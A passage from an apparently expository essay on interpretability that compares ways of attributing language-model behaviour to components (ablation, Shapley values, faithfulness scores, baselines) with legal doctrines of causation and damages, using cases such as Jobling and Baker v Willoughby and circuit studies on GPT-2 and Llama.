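| 8.6 | Steers copying away from the repeated name | 1.21 | −0.02 | 1.24 |
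| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repetition | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |

Head 8.6 ranks first of 144 heads by the effect of removing it and 133rd by the effect of restoring it. A researcher who published only one of these rankings could call it the most important head in the model or one of the least important. Head 9.9 has the largest restoration effect of any head, but removing it does little damage because other heads perform the same function. Removing head 9.6 improves the result.

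### Why the interaction is hard to remove

Ranking heads by restoration leaves the interaction out, which helps with redundant heads. Seven of the eight known backups are among the top 16 heads by restoration, but they are scattered between 11th and 128th by removal. However, ranking by restoration also places heads 8.6 and 5.5, which only pass on information for other heads to use, far down the list. Restoring one of them in a sentence with three unrelated names has almost no effect, because the rest of the network isn't carrying the signals that head uses.

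Researchers could instead choose partner sentences closer to the original, which lowers the limit on the interaction. Swapping the two names does this, and the rankings then largely agree. But the partner sentence still repeats a name, so the experiment no longer tests whether the model detects a repetition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that this experiment would have left out the heads responsible for detecting it.

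Patching a group together avoids having to separate its members, but the result includes their interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the joint effect of removing a pair is the sum of the separate effects plus a cross-interaction, which equals the result of Kadu and colleagues' test with the sign reversed. The cross-interaction is therefore positive if either component is enough and negative if both are needed. Larger groups add a term for every pair, triple and so on, so the number of terms grows exponentially. Both signs occur in GPT-2 small when it completes a date with a later year. Ablating one early MLP lowers the score by 0.374, ablating the next lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The first MLP in the network has negative cross-interactions with each of the next three, as we would expect if they rely on its output.

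Testing heads in pairs can also miss interactions that appear when a larger group is removed. One known backup head has a cross-interaction of only 0.008 with head 9.9, but 0.596 with the three main copying heads together. To find it, a researcher has to know which three heads to remove, and conditional co-ablation requires the same knowledge. Another backup, which behaves much like a main copying head, shows no clear cross-interaction with the three, so a researcher who tests the right group can still miss some backups.

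Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the interaction as a finding instead of trying to eliminate it. A negative value may mean that other components do the same work, and a positive one may mean that the component relies on them. The sign is not conclusive, since one of the eight backups has a clearly positive interaction. Still, the four runs take little compute, and a large interaction is a reason not to treat any single number as the component's contribution.

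### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value deals with interactions by averaging over them. If V(S) is the output when only the components in the set S are present, the value for component i is

φ(i) = average over all orders of [V(S with i) − V(S)]

where S contains the components already present when i joins. Adding components in one order retraces the steps of removing them in the reverse order, so it does not matter which we do.

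The Shapley value is appealing because it satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total, components that play interchangeable roles get equal shares, and a component that never changes the score gets zero. If we add two scores together, each component's share of the combined score is the sum of its shares of the two. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) explains that no other rule satisfies all four conditions.

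None of these conditions defines what it means for a component to be absent. Suppose a score is the sum of two activations, which are 4 and 2 on this input and average 4 and 1 over all inputs. If "absent" means set to zero, the Shapley values are 4 and 2, for a total of 6. If it means set to the average, they are 0 and 1, for a total of 1. The shares add up to the total in both cases, but changing the baseline changes both the total and how it is divided.

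*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) explicitly uses a contrasting prompt as its baseline. It divides an attention head's importance among three channels: the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the values, which determine what it copies. A channel counted as absent carries information from the contrasting prompt, so the three shares add up to the difference between taking all three channels from the original prompt and taking all three from the contrasting one.

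Three channels have only eight combinations to run, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, so an exact calculation is impossible. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) samples random orders instead, which gives an unbiased estimate. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and even 1,000 orders would take about 144,000 runs for a single input. *Neuron Shapley* reduces the work by skipping the part of each order where so little of the network is left that its performance is negligible. It also stops sampling a neuron once it is clear whether that neuron is among the most important. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach.

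When we average a component's effect over random orders, the component is equally likely to fall anywhere in each order, so in about half of them we measure its effect while at least half the other components are missing. These badly damaged networks count as much as nearly intact ones, although we may learn little from them about how the model works on an ordinary input. The degree of responsibility uses the smallest set of changes instead of an average, but Chockler and Halpern prove that finding that set is also computationally hard.

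### Being a cause and bearing a share

Tort law separates whether someone caused a harm from how much they should pay. Under the American Law Institute's draft rules on causation, wrongful conduct need only be one of the causes of a harm, and a separate volume covers how to divide liability. A railway whose fire merged with another is therefore a cause of the whole loss.

The type of liability determines how much the victim can recover from each wrongdoer. Suppose two careless campers start fires that merge and destroy a lodge worth $100,000, and each should bear half the loss. Under *joint and several liability*, the owner can recover the full $100,000 from either camper, who can then claim $50,000 from the other. Under *several liability*, each camper owes the owner only $50,000. The campers caused the same harm under either rule, but if one is bankrupt, the other bears the shortfall under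 joint and several liability, while the owner bears it under several liability.

American law then divides the loss in two steps. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) illustrates them with a case from the Restatement. Driver A parks dangerously, and B carelessly drives into A's car, damaging his own. While B stands carelessly in the road looking at the damage, C carelessly hits him. The court first divides the harm by causation. C played no part in the damage to B's car, so C pays nothing towards it, but all three contributed to B's injuries. The court then applies *comparative responsibility*, dividing each part of the harm among those who caused it in line with how responsible each was. B's own share reduces what he recovers.

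Ferey and Dehez argue that a version of the Shapley value reproduces both steps. Suppose a careless driver causes $60,000 of harm, and a doctor's careless treatment adds $40,000, for a total loss of $100,000. The driver's separate effect is the full $100,000, because without the accident the doctor would have had no patient to harm. The doctor's is $40,000, so the two effects add up to more than the total loss.

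To find the Shapley values, we add the two wrongs in each order. If the driver comes first, he adds $60,000 and the doctor adds $40,000. If the doctor comes first, he adds nothing and the driver adds $100,000. The averages are $80,000 for the driver and $20,000 for the doctor. In effect, the driver pays for the original injury, and the two split the cost of the aggravation equally because it required both wrongs.

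If a court thinks the doctor is more to blame, it can give him a greater weight. If he bears three-quarters of the aggravation, he pays $30,000 and the driver pays $70,000. But no weighting can make him pay towards the original injury. Ferey and Dehez prove that, in cases like this, the possible weightings produce exactly the divisions in which everyone pays at least the harm they would have caused alone and at most the harm they added. Causation therefore limits the doctor's payment to between $0 and $40,000, and the court chooses a figure in that range by judging responsibility. When every wrong was necessary for the whole harm, each person's share can be anything from nothing to the full amount, so causation gives no guidance on how to divide it.

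The legal version also has a ready-made baseline. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez define the harm caused by a group as the harm that would have occurred if everyone outside it had not acted wrongfully. The duty of care determines what counts as not acting wrongfully, as it does in the but-for test.

### What equal shares describe

Two cases in the same paper show how little we can learn from a Shapley value about how a harm happened. In one, three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of poison into a pond, and more than 75 units kill the fish. In the other, three people put weights of 6, 3 and 3 units on a railway bridge, which collapses under a train if the added weight reaches 6 units. We can calculate the credit in each case by the methods above, listing the largest contributor first.

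| Case | Effect of removing one | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Bridge | 0, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

The large polluter was necessary but not sufficient to kill the fish, and the large weight was sufficient but not necessary to bring down the bridge, yet they have the same Shapley value. If we add the firms one at a time, the large polluter completes the lethal dose unless it goes first, so it does so in four of the six orders. If we add the weights one at a time, the large weight brings the bridge down unless it goes last, which is also four of the six. Swapping necessity for sufficiency reverses each order, which doesn't change an average over all of them. This is also why both rows of the first table have Shapley values of 1/2.

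The same thing happens when a component interacts with the rest of a network. If we treat them as two players, the component's Shapley value is halfway between its removal and restoration effects, so it gets half the interaction. The value is about 1.43 for head 9.9 and 0.60 for head 8.6. Head 9.9 can supply the answer almost on its own, while head 8.6 has no effect without the rest of the network. This difference is lost in the Shapley values, which make it look as if head 9.9 just does more of the same kind of work.

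Backups cause a worse problem, because equal shares give credit to something that did nothing. In a network with a main component and a full-strength backup, the output formula treats the two symmetrically, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 even though the backup was inactive. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about a model's inputs. A bank checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, whose credit is bad, without looking at her score. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, tends to divide responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit. If we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check, only her gender was a cause.

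The degree of responsibility does better here because the backup gets 0. The main component's degree depends on which imagined states we allow. Chockler and Halpern discuss Suzy, whose rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's accurate throw would have. Suzy's degree is 1 if we allow a state in which she doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit the bottle. If we reject that state as unreasonable, we have to imagine Billy not throwing, and her degree falls to 1/2. Freezing a backup at zero while removing the main component also raises the question of whether the imagined state is reasonable.

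Equal shares are therefore more often a way to divide payment than a description of how the causes worked. Courts have good reason to divide payment, because someone has to bear the victim's loss. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules that Ferey and Dehez quote, presume equal shares when several activities probably contributed but none caused the whole damage or any identifiable part of it. This presumption lets courts decide without better information. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that the NESS test and the Shapley value both give potential wrongdoers the right incentives to take care, and prefers the Shapley value partly for its mathematical properties. These reasons support a rule for dividing payment but don't explain how the harm happened.

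Researchers seldom have to divide a total among causes, as a court does when it apportions damages. When effects add, every method gives the same shares, and those shares describe what each component contributed relative to the stated baseline. When effects don't add, a researcher can report the removal effect, the restoration effect and the interaction separately. If a method needs a single weight for each component, as *Circuit Fingerprints* does for the channels of a head, the Shapley value is a reasonable convention. It is a poor guide to what an engineer can safely delete, because each of two duplicate components gets 1/2 even though deleting either one alone has no effect.

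## Measuring how large the effect was

Dividing an effect into shares requires first measuring the whole effect, and the baseline is only one of the choices in that measurement. Teng analyses loss along three dimensions, which he calls currency, comparator and measure. The currency is the thing that someone may have lost, such as earnings or the use of a leg. The comparator is the position that the court compares with the claimant's actual position. The measure converts the difference into money.

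Teng writes only about law. The matching with ablation experiments in this table is our own.

| Dimension | In a claim for damages | In an ablation experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | What the claimant lost | The behaviour scored |
| Comparator | The position without the wrong | The baseline |
| Measure | A sum of money | The scale or normalisation |

Teng argues that the currency has to come first, because we can't compare two positions until we know what to compare. English courts, for example, do not count the cost of raising a healthy child as a loss, however much poorer it makes the parents. He treats the measure as a practical step after a court has found a loss, and warns against confusing it with the other dimensions. Researchers can make a similar mistake when they change the behaviour they are scoring and think they have only changed the scale.

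### Before the wrong, or without it

A court could compare the claimant's position after the wrong with their position before it, or with the position they would have been in had it not happened. When the lorry knocked down the garden wall on the day it was due to be demolished, the owner was worse off than he had been that morning, but by evening he was no worse off than he would have been anyway.

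Judges usually describe damages as restoring the claimant to the position they "would have been in" without the wrong. Measured this way, the loss can change between the wrong and the trial, because later events affect what the claimant would have had. Teng notes that property may be an exception, since courts sometimes treat the loss as fixed at the moment of damage.

The two comparisons often agree. *Performance Cars Ltd v Abraham*, on e-lawresources, describes a Rolls-Royce that two careless drivers hit, two weeks apart. After the first collision, the car needed a £75 respray. The owner won a judgment for that sum but never received the money, and tried to recover it from the second driver. Lord Evershed said that the second driver had hit a car that already needed respraying. The car needed the respray before the second collision and would have needed it without that collision, so the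 second driver owed nothing for it.

The UK Supreme Court used the same reasoning to decide *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024), a dispute about Japanese knotweed on land that Mr Davies had bought in 2004. The council's breach of duty began only in 2013. According to LawTeacher's *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council*, the land had lost value long before then, and there was no evidence that the breach had made the loss worse.

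### A proven cause and a small loss

In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co* (New Hampshire Supreme Court, 1932), a 14-year-old boy sitting high on the girders of a bridge lost his balance and grabbed an electric wire to save himself. The wires there normally carried no current in the daytime, but this one did, and it electrocuted him. The court held that the company owed a duty of care even to boys who had no right to climb there.

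The current killed the boy before the fall could kill or injure him. The company argued that it owed no damages. According to Casebriefs' *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co*, the jury had to decide whether it owed any, because the boy would have died or been seriously injured anyway. If the fall would have killed him, he lost only a few seconds of life to the current, but if it would have disabled him, he lost the life he would have lived with a disability.

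Using his position before the wrong as the baseline would not necessarily give a larger figure. An hour before he touched the wire he had a whole life ahead of him, but just before he touched it he was already falling, so anyone who uses this baseline has to specify how long before the wrong it is set.

*Doomed Steamers and Merged Fires* (Dillof, 2014) gives the example of a negligent taxi driver who kills a teacher with untreatable brain cancer. The teacher would have had to stop work in six months, so the driver pays for only six months of lost wages, although he caused the death.

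Lawyers disagree about a variation in which the teacher is healthy and the crash permanently disables him on his way to a cruise. The ship sails without him and hits an iceberg, and everyone aboard drowns. Dillof takes the minority view that the sinking should reduce the damages, but only in cases where the claimant would otherwise have suffered the very same harm. Others try to distinguish the ship from the cancer by asking what was foreseeable. Dillof's answer seems right if damages measure what the teacher would have earned without the crash, because the teacher would have earned nothing after the sinking. The opposite view makes more sense if damages measure what his prospects were worth at the moment of the crash, when nobody knew about the iceberg.

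### A later illness and a later shooting

The House of Lords case *Jobling v Associated Dairies Ltd* (1981) shows how much money can depend on the choice of baseline. Mr Jobling hurt his back at work in 1973, and by 1976 he could do only sedentary work. An unrelated spinal disease then left him unable to work at all by the end of that year. The trial judge valued his full earnings from then on at £13,650 and awarded him half, £6,825, because the back injury had halved his earning capacity.

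| Comparison for the period after the disease | Loss of earnings |
|---|---|
| His position before the injury | £13,650 |
| His position without the injury, ignoring the disease throughout | £6,825 |
| His position without the injury, including the disease | £0 |

The Court of Appeal set aside the £6,825, and the House of Lords agreed. Courts already reduce awards for future earnings to allow for the chance of illness. Lord Wilberforce thought it followed that a court should take account of an illness that has actually happened, though he admitted that the argument was somewhat circular. Both sides accepted that the disease would have counted if it had been present but dormant in 1973. Lord Wilberforce did not want doctors and judges to have to decide cases on when a disease had begun.

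*Baker v Willoughby*, an earlier House of Lords decision, had reached the opposite result. e-lawresources' *Baker v Willoughby* describes a man who had to take a lower-paid job after a driver injured his leg. Robbers later shot him in the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that he owed nothing for the period after the shooting because the injured leg no longer existed, but the court held him liable for that period too.

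Suppose the man earned £100 a week before the accident, £80 after it and £50 after the shooting. The robbers could say, like the second driver in *Performance Cars*, that they had injured someone who was already earning only £80, so they owed £30. The driver could say that the shooting would have reduced the man's earnings anyway, so the driver now owed nothing for the accident. If both arguments succeeded, the man would be £50 a week worse off but could claim only £30. If the driver has to go on paying £20, the man recovers the full £50.

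Teng treats this as a justified exception, in which courts leave other people's wrongs out of the comparison. But Lord Wilberforce doubted the reasoning in *Baker*, and pointed out that the victim might also have received compensation from a public scheme for victims of crime. He concluded that no universal rule could deal fairly with successive injuries, because insurance and state benefits also affect how much a person really loses.

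Nothing that happens inside a network is a wrong, so *Baker* has no real counterpart there, but the rest of the analysis carries over better. A researcher can read the score from the residual stream just before and just after a component adds its output. The difference is the component's direct contribution, and measuring it resembles a comparison with the position before the wrong. Ablation instead shows what the final score would have been with a different activation, including the resulting changes in every later component.

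Self-repair can make these figures differ widely, as it did in the 410M Pythia model. The heads removed from that model had contributed 0.80 to the logit difference, but removing them slightly improved the result.

### One output, two percentages

Even when both sides agree to ask what would have happened without the wrong, the details of that hypothetical can decide the whole claim. Teng discusses *British Gas Trading Ltd v Shell UK Ltd*, in which a gas seller failed to keep the reserve its contract required. The seller could have lowered the required reserve, which would also have reduced how much expensive gas the buyer had to take. The buyer claimed £61 million, arguing that the seller would have done this. The seller's comparison assumed that it had kept the full reserve, in which case the buyer would have paid the same and lost nothing. The Court of Appeal accepted the seller's comparison,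 even though keeping the full reserve had been impossible.

Researchers often express an effect as a percentage, which brings the comparator into the measure as well. The usual formula is the *faithfulness score*, the same calculation as the restored share in Zhang and Nanda's noise experiments:

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The corrupted run can use a different prompt instead of added noise, and the result then depends on which prompt the researcher chooses.

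Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and 2 in the patched run. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names and the model prefers the other name just as strongly, the corrupted logit difference is −4. The faithfulness is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75%. If the corrupted prompt instead has three unrelated names and a logit difference of 0, the faithfulness is (2 − 0) / (4 − 0), or 50%. We kept the patched logit difference at 2 to isolate the effect of the formula. In a real experiment it would usually change too, because the patched run takes everything outside the tested components from the corrupted prompt.

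The percentage becomes unstable when the corrupted prompt hardly damages the behaviour. With a clean score of 4 and a corrupted score of 3.5, a patched score of 2 gives −1.5 / 0.5, or −300%. If nine other prompts each gave 50%, the average over all ten would be 15%. Wong and colleagues average their scores over prompts, but this is probably less of a problem for them because their corrupted prompts change the right answer. Reporting the three raw scores with the percentage would let readers check for this problem.

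For a whole circuit, Mueller and colleagues use the same formula, but the scale runs from the score with every component ablated to the full model's score. Wang and colleagues instead reported the difference between the circuit's score and the model's. These measures can rank circuits differently. If the score with every component ablated is 0, a circuit that scores 8 when its model scores 10 recovers 80% and falls short by 2, while one that scores 1 when its model scores 2 recovers only 50% but falls short by 1.

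A circuit can also score above 100%. If the full model scores 4 and a circuit without the copy-suppression heads scores 5, the circuit's faithfulness is 125%. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the components that help with a task and reproducing everything the model does. A score of 125% is better than 100% for the first aim and worse for the second. They therefore calculate faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and report two measures. One is the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. The other is the area between the curve and 100%, where zero is best.

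The choice of measure affected their 2025 comparison of methods. One method learns which connections to keep by trying to preserve the full model's behaviour. As expected from that training objective, it did well on distance from the full model but was less competitive on task performance. So a claim that one method finds better circuits than another may hold on one measure but not the other, even when both are based on the logit difference.

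### Which output to score

Researchers must also choose the underlying score. Suppose a model can continue a sentence with the right name, the wrong name or one other word. On the original input, their logits are 4, 0 and 4. Component A suppresses the wrong name, and ablating it raises that name's logit to 2. Component B suppresses the other word, and ablating it raises that word's logit to 5. *Loss* here is minus the natural logarithm of the right name's probability, so a higher loss is worse.

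| Run | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Without A | 2 | 47% | 0.76 |
| Without B | 4 | 27% | 1.32 |

The logit difference compares only the two names, so by that measure A matters and B has no effect. Measured by probability or loss, B matters far more than A. In Teng's terms, these scores differ in currency. A researcher has good reason to ignore B when studying how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over "John", but not when studying why it says "Mary" rather than any other word.

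Probability and loss always rank ablations in the same order on a single prompt, because loss rises whenever the right answer's probability falls. Averaging over several prompts can reverse the order. Suppose ablating C lowers the right answer's probability from 90% to 60% on one prompt and has no effect on another. Ablating D has no effect on the first prompt but lowers the probability from 10% to 1% on the second. The average fall in probability is 15 percentage points for C and 4.5 for D, while the average rise in loss is about 0.20 for C and 1.15 for D. The reversal comes from the choice of measure, since both scores describe the right answer's probability but weight changes in it differently.

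Probability also cannot fall below zero, so if a corrupted run gives the right name a probability of 1%, a component that works against that name can lower that probability by at most one percentage point. The logit difference can keep falling, so it is better for detecting components that work against the right name.

Wong and colleagues use the logit of the clean answer by itself, which has a different weakness. Adding the same number to every token's logit changes the clean answer's logit but none of the probabilities. Suppose the clean answer's logit is 10 in the clean run and 6 in the corrupted run, and a patch adds 2 to every logit in the corrupted run. The faithfulness score is (8 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 50%, even though the patch doesn't change the model's predictions. Using the difference between two logits avoids this, because the added number cancels out.

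Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference for their 2025 benchmark, following experiments that Zhang and Nanda first published in 2023. Mueller's group still says no choice is perfect, because the metric, like the corrupted prompt, helps define the task. The logit difference is a sensible default for a task with two competing answers. In ordinary text, many continuations may be acceptable, so it's much less obvious which two tokens to compare.

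### Loss that someone could have avoided

A claimant generally can't recover a loss that reasonable steps would have avoided, a rule known as *mitigation*. Suppose a seller fails to deliver flour it promised at £200 a tonne, and other sellers charge £230. The buyer can recover £30 a tonne. If the buyer instead closes its bakery and loses far more, a court may still assess damages as though the buyer had bought flour elsewhere. Teng describes this as altering the facts on the actual side of the comparison, since the buyer never made that purchase.

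Optimal ablation makes a similar deduction by replacing the component with whichever constant does the least damage. In the film-review example, setting the component to zero produced an average loss of 26, while the best constant produced a loss of 1. The other 25 came from a poor choice of replacement. In the bakery's case too, the larger figure includes damage that a better substitute would have prevented. Both deductions adjust the damaged position, although that position is real for the bakery and imagined for the network.

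Tort law and optimal ablation are less alike in how good they require the substitute to be. In *Darbishire v Warran*, published in Lloyd's Law Reports in 1963, repairing a damaged car cost more than the car had been worth. Lord Justice Pearson asked whether the owner had "acted reasonably as between himself and the defendant". An owner can act reasonably without finding the cheapest replacement available. Optimal ablation uses data about the whole task to look for the best possible constant, so it deducts more than a standard of reasonable effort would.

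A substitute also costs a claimant money, which is part of the damages, like the bakery's extra £30 for flour. A replacement activation has no price. If researchers could choose a different one for every input, they could put back the original activation each time and measure no loss. Li and Janson prevent this by requiring the replacement to be the same constant for every input. The remaining loss is the value of information that no constant can supply, unlike the bakery's £30, which is the price of getting the same flour from someone else.

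Courts also use mitigation to encourage people to limit their own losses. This reason does not apply to networks, because a network cannot switch to a better constant by itself. If an engineer deletes a component without replacing it, the film-review model's loss is the full 26, however small it would have been with a well-chosen substitute.

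## Whether findings survive a change of baseline

Some findings hold under any reasonable baseline. In the speeding example, the pedestrian would have escaped the head injury if the driver had been going 30 mph or 25 mph, so a court could find that speeding caused that injury without deciding which speed the law required. Whether speeding caused the broken leg depends on that decision, because the leg would have been broken at 30 mph but not at 25.

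A researcher can check a finding about a network in the same way, by repeating the experiment with a different replacement value but the same model, prompts, scoring and search method. Published comparisons often change something else too.

Researchers use a baseline twice, first to decide which components belong to a circuit and then to measure the damage from ablating it. Changing the baseline in the first step can alter the list of components, while changing it only in the second step can alter only the measured damage.

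### The same circuits under zeros and averages

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* changed the baseline only at the second stage. The paper tests whether a circuit found for one task is specific to that task, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, name completion and multiple-choice science questions. It finds the circuits with two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component from a paired input. This is much faster than running every patch.

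The main experiments set a circuit's activations to zero, and an appendix repeats them with averages over the paired inputs. The table gives two results for each baseline. "Extra damage to own task" is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's. "Damage beyond chance" is how much more accuracy is lost from ablating a circuit than from ablating randomly chosen components of the same number and type, as a share of normal accuracy.

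| Circuit made of | Search method | Extra damage to own task: zero | Extra damage to own task: average | Damage beyond chance: zero | Damage beyond chance: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | 56% | 59% |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 | 11% | 14% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | 49% | 49% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 | 50% | 45% |

The paper's main conclusion holds under both baselines. Ablating a circuit made of whole heads and MLPs damages other tasks almost as much as the circuit's own task, while ablating a circuit made of neurons has a much more specific effect. For heads and MLPs, the accuracy losses under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, circuit and task. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP.

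Individual effect sizes were less stable. In Llama-3.2-3B, the extra damage from EAP-IG's neuron circuits rose from 19.9 points with zeros to 32.2 with averages. Some very small effects changed sign, such as the figure for heads and MLPs in the same model, which went from −0.6 with zeros to 2.9 with averages.

One of these results depended far more on the search method than on the baseline. For heads and MLPs, switching the baseline from zeros to averages raised the damage beyond chance from 56% to 59%, while switching the search method from EAP-IG to RelP lowered it from 56% to 11%.

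This is good evidence that a broad contrast between two kinds of circuit holds whether the baseline is zeros or averages. The paper used the same circuits in both tests, so the result is not evidence about which components belong in a circuit.

### Finding the circuits again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) changed the baseline at the first stage in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first posted in October 2025. Their circuits consist of *edges*, which are connections from one component to a later one. They measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the number of distinct edges in the two combined, which gives 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges.

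One study searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven configurations of EAP-IG and related methods. Three of the seven differ only in the baseline, which is the activation on a paired input, a single average activation used at all positions in the text, or a separate average for each position. The tasks were name completion, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a date with a later year.

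The edge counts in the table follow from the published sizes and overlaps. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which Méloux and colleagues kept the method the same and drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed. That column gives the average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits.

| Task | Baselines compared | Edges shared | Overlap | Average overlap after resampling prompts |
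|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | One average, paired input | 16 of 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Later year | One average, average per position | 14 of 47 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Name completion | Average per position, one average | 2 of 11 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Name completion | Average per position, paired input | 2 of 11 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | Paired input, one average | 24 of 25 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Verb agreement | Paired input, average per position | 21 of 26 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

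On the date task, the circuit found with paired inputs has 16 edges. The circuit found with a single average has 28, including all 16 of those. On verb agreement, the two circuits differ by one edge.

The name-completion circuits look much less stable, but they reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. They had six or seven edges each and gave a different answer from the full model on 69–82% of prompts. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence about how a more faithful circuit would respond to a change of baseline.

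The baseline looks even less important in light of the last column. In four of the six comparisons, resampling the prompts reduced the overlap more than changing the baseline did, or about as much. The two name-completion figures are below the resampling average, but the overlaps between resampled circuits varied so much on that task (a standard deviation of about 0.26) that 0.18 is not unusual.

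The baseline may still affect the findings. Each baseline comparison used a single dataset, and resampling is a fairly severe test because each new dataset leaves out many of the original prompts. A better experiment would be to find circuits on many resampled datasets under each baseline. If circuits overlap by 0.6 on average whether or not they share a baseline, changing the baseline adds no variation beyond that from resampling. If the average falls to 0.2 when the baselines differ, changing the baseline adds a lot.

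Méloux and colleagues highlight a lower overlap on the date task, only 0.086, or 3 edges out of 35. But that comparison changed the baseline from the average to paired inputs and also combined the scores from different prompts by taking their median instead of their sum. Changing the baseline alone gave an overlap of 0.57, so the baseline cannot explain the whole drop.

### Turning up the noise

In the same study, Méloux and colleagues tested a baseline made from random noise. They added the noise to the starting encodings of the words in GPT-2 small and used the resulting activations as replacements. They searched for circuits at nine noise strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength, and their overlap varied most at about 0.2.

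They conclude that a question about which components matter has to specify the strength of the noise, since the components that carry the effect of a small disturbance may differ from those that carry the effect of a large one. That seems right in principle. A network may cancel out slight noise in a name at an early layer, leaving no effect for later components to carry.

The peak at 0.2 is weaker support for this than it appears, because it measures how much the overlaps between circuits varied at that strength, not which components became important between one strength and the next. The peak could also mean that noise of about 0.2 destroys the behaviour on some random draws but not others. Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that a model can still find the right answer under slightly weaker noise fits that reading.

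Méloux and colleagues recommend trying a range of strengths instead of picking one. This is easy for noise, and a component that appears at every strength is a safer finding than one that appears only near 0.2.

### A score of 0.00 and a score of 0.92

A much larger apparent effect comes from *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026). The method trains a model to perform a behaviour through fewer edges. It repeatedly cuts the edges that seem least important, then adjusts a small set of added weights so that the model still gives its original outputs. Cutting an edge means replacing its activation with the one from a paired prompt that has a different answer.

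One behaviour is completing a Python function's documentation with the right argument name. When Senthil Kumar replaced the paired activations with averages, two of these circuits stopped working altogether, but a third still worked well.

| Model | Edges kept | Edges in the whole network | Share of edges cut | Accuracy with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 3,537 | 98.2% | 0.00 |
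| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 20,329 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 8,993 | 94.3% | 0.92 |

All three scores use the same baseline, so the gap between 0.00 and 0.92 reflects differences between the circuits, not the effect of changing the baseline. The Gemma circuit comes from a different model and keeps an eighth as many edges as the circuit that scored 0.92. The two Llama circuits each keep 512 edges, but they come from different models, and 512 edges are less than half as large a share of the bigger network. Each model also has its own added weights. Any of these differences might explain why one circuit survived.

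To isolate the effect of the baseline, we would score the same circuit twice, once with paired activations and once with averages. The closest available comparison is with Senthil Kumar's final circuits for these models, which scored 0.97 to 1.00 with paired activations. Although the circuits differ, the contrast is still striking for Gemma, where three edges were enough with paired activations in the rest of the network but 64 were not enough with averages there.

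Choosing at random among the four argument names would give an accuracy of about 0.25. A score of 0.00 therefore suggests that the averages were steering the model towards a wrong name, since a model that merely lacked the information should sometimes have guessed correctly.

Circuits of similar accuracy in the untrained models were about as sensitive to the baseline when they cut a similar share of edges. The training therefore does not seem to explain the failure, even though the added weights learned to work alongside paired activations and were never exposed to the averages. Senthil Kumar suggests that the sensitivity grows with the share of the network that is replaced, and the three circuits in the table fit that pattern. This would also help explain why *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found so little difference between baselines. Its experiments ablated the circuit and left most of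 the network running normally, whereas these experiments replaced almost everything except the circuit.

### Two groups of heads that averages could not separate

*Thinking Sparks!* compares attention heads that appeared in circuits only after a model was trained in reasoning with heads that appeared only in the original model's circuits. In a small pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, replacing five heads from either group with averages lowered the score on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, from about 60 to about 50. In the paper's main experiments, which used zeros instead, replacing the newer heads lowered the AMC score from 66.2 to 59.0, and replacing the older ones lowered it to 53.0.

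The result was a tie with averages but not with zeros, but we can't confidently attribute the difference to the baseline. The starting scores differ, and the main experiments zeroed between five and ten heads, which may not have been the five in the pilot. The published scores also fit a test of 83 problems, on which six points would be five problems.

Even with zeros as the baseline, which group of heads mattered more depended on the test. The older heads mattered more on AMC and a set of graduate-level science questions, while the newer heads mattered more on two years of AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Zeroing the older heads made no difference on one of those two years.

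The paper gives the tie between the two groups of heads as one reason for preferring zeros. The other is that suitable inputs to average over are hard to find when the problems vary so much in length and content. This second reason is sound, but the first is risky because the two groups may really have mattered equally, and a researcher who chooses a baseline for its ability to separate them will tend to find a separation. The paper is more careful in interpreting the results with zeros, treating a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

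### Variation that has nothing to do with the baseline

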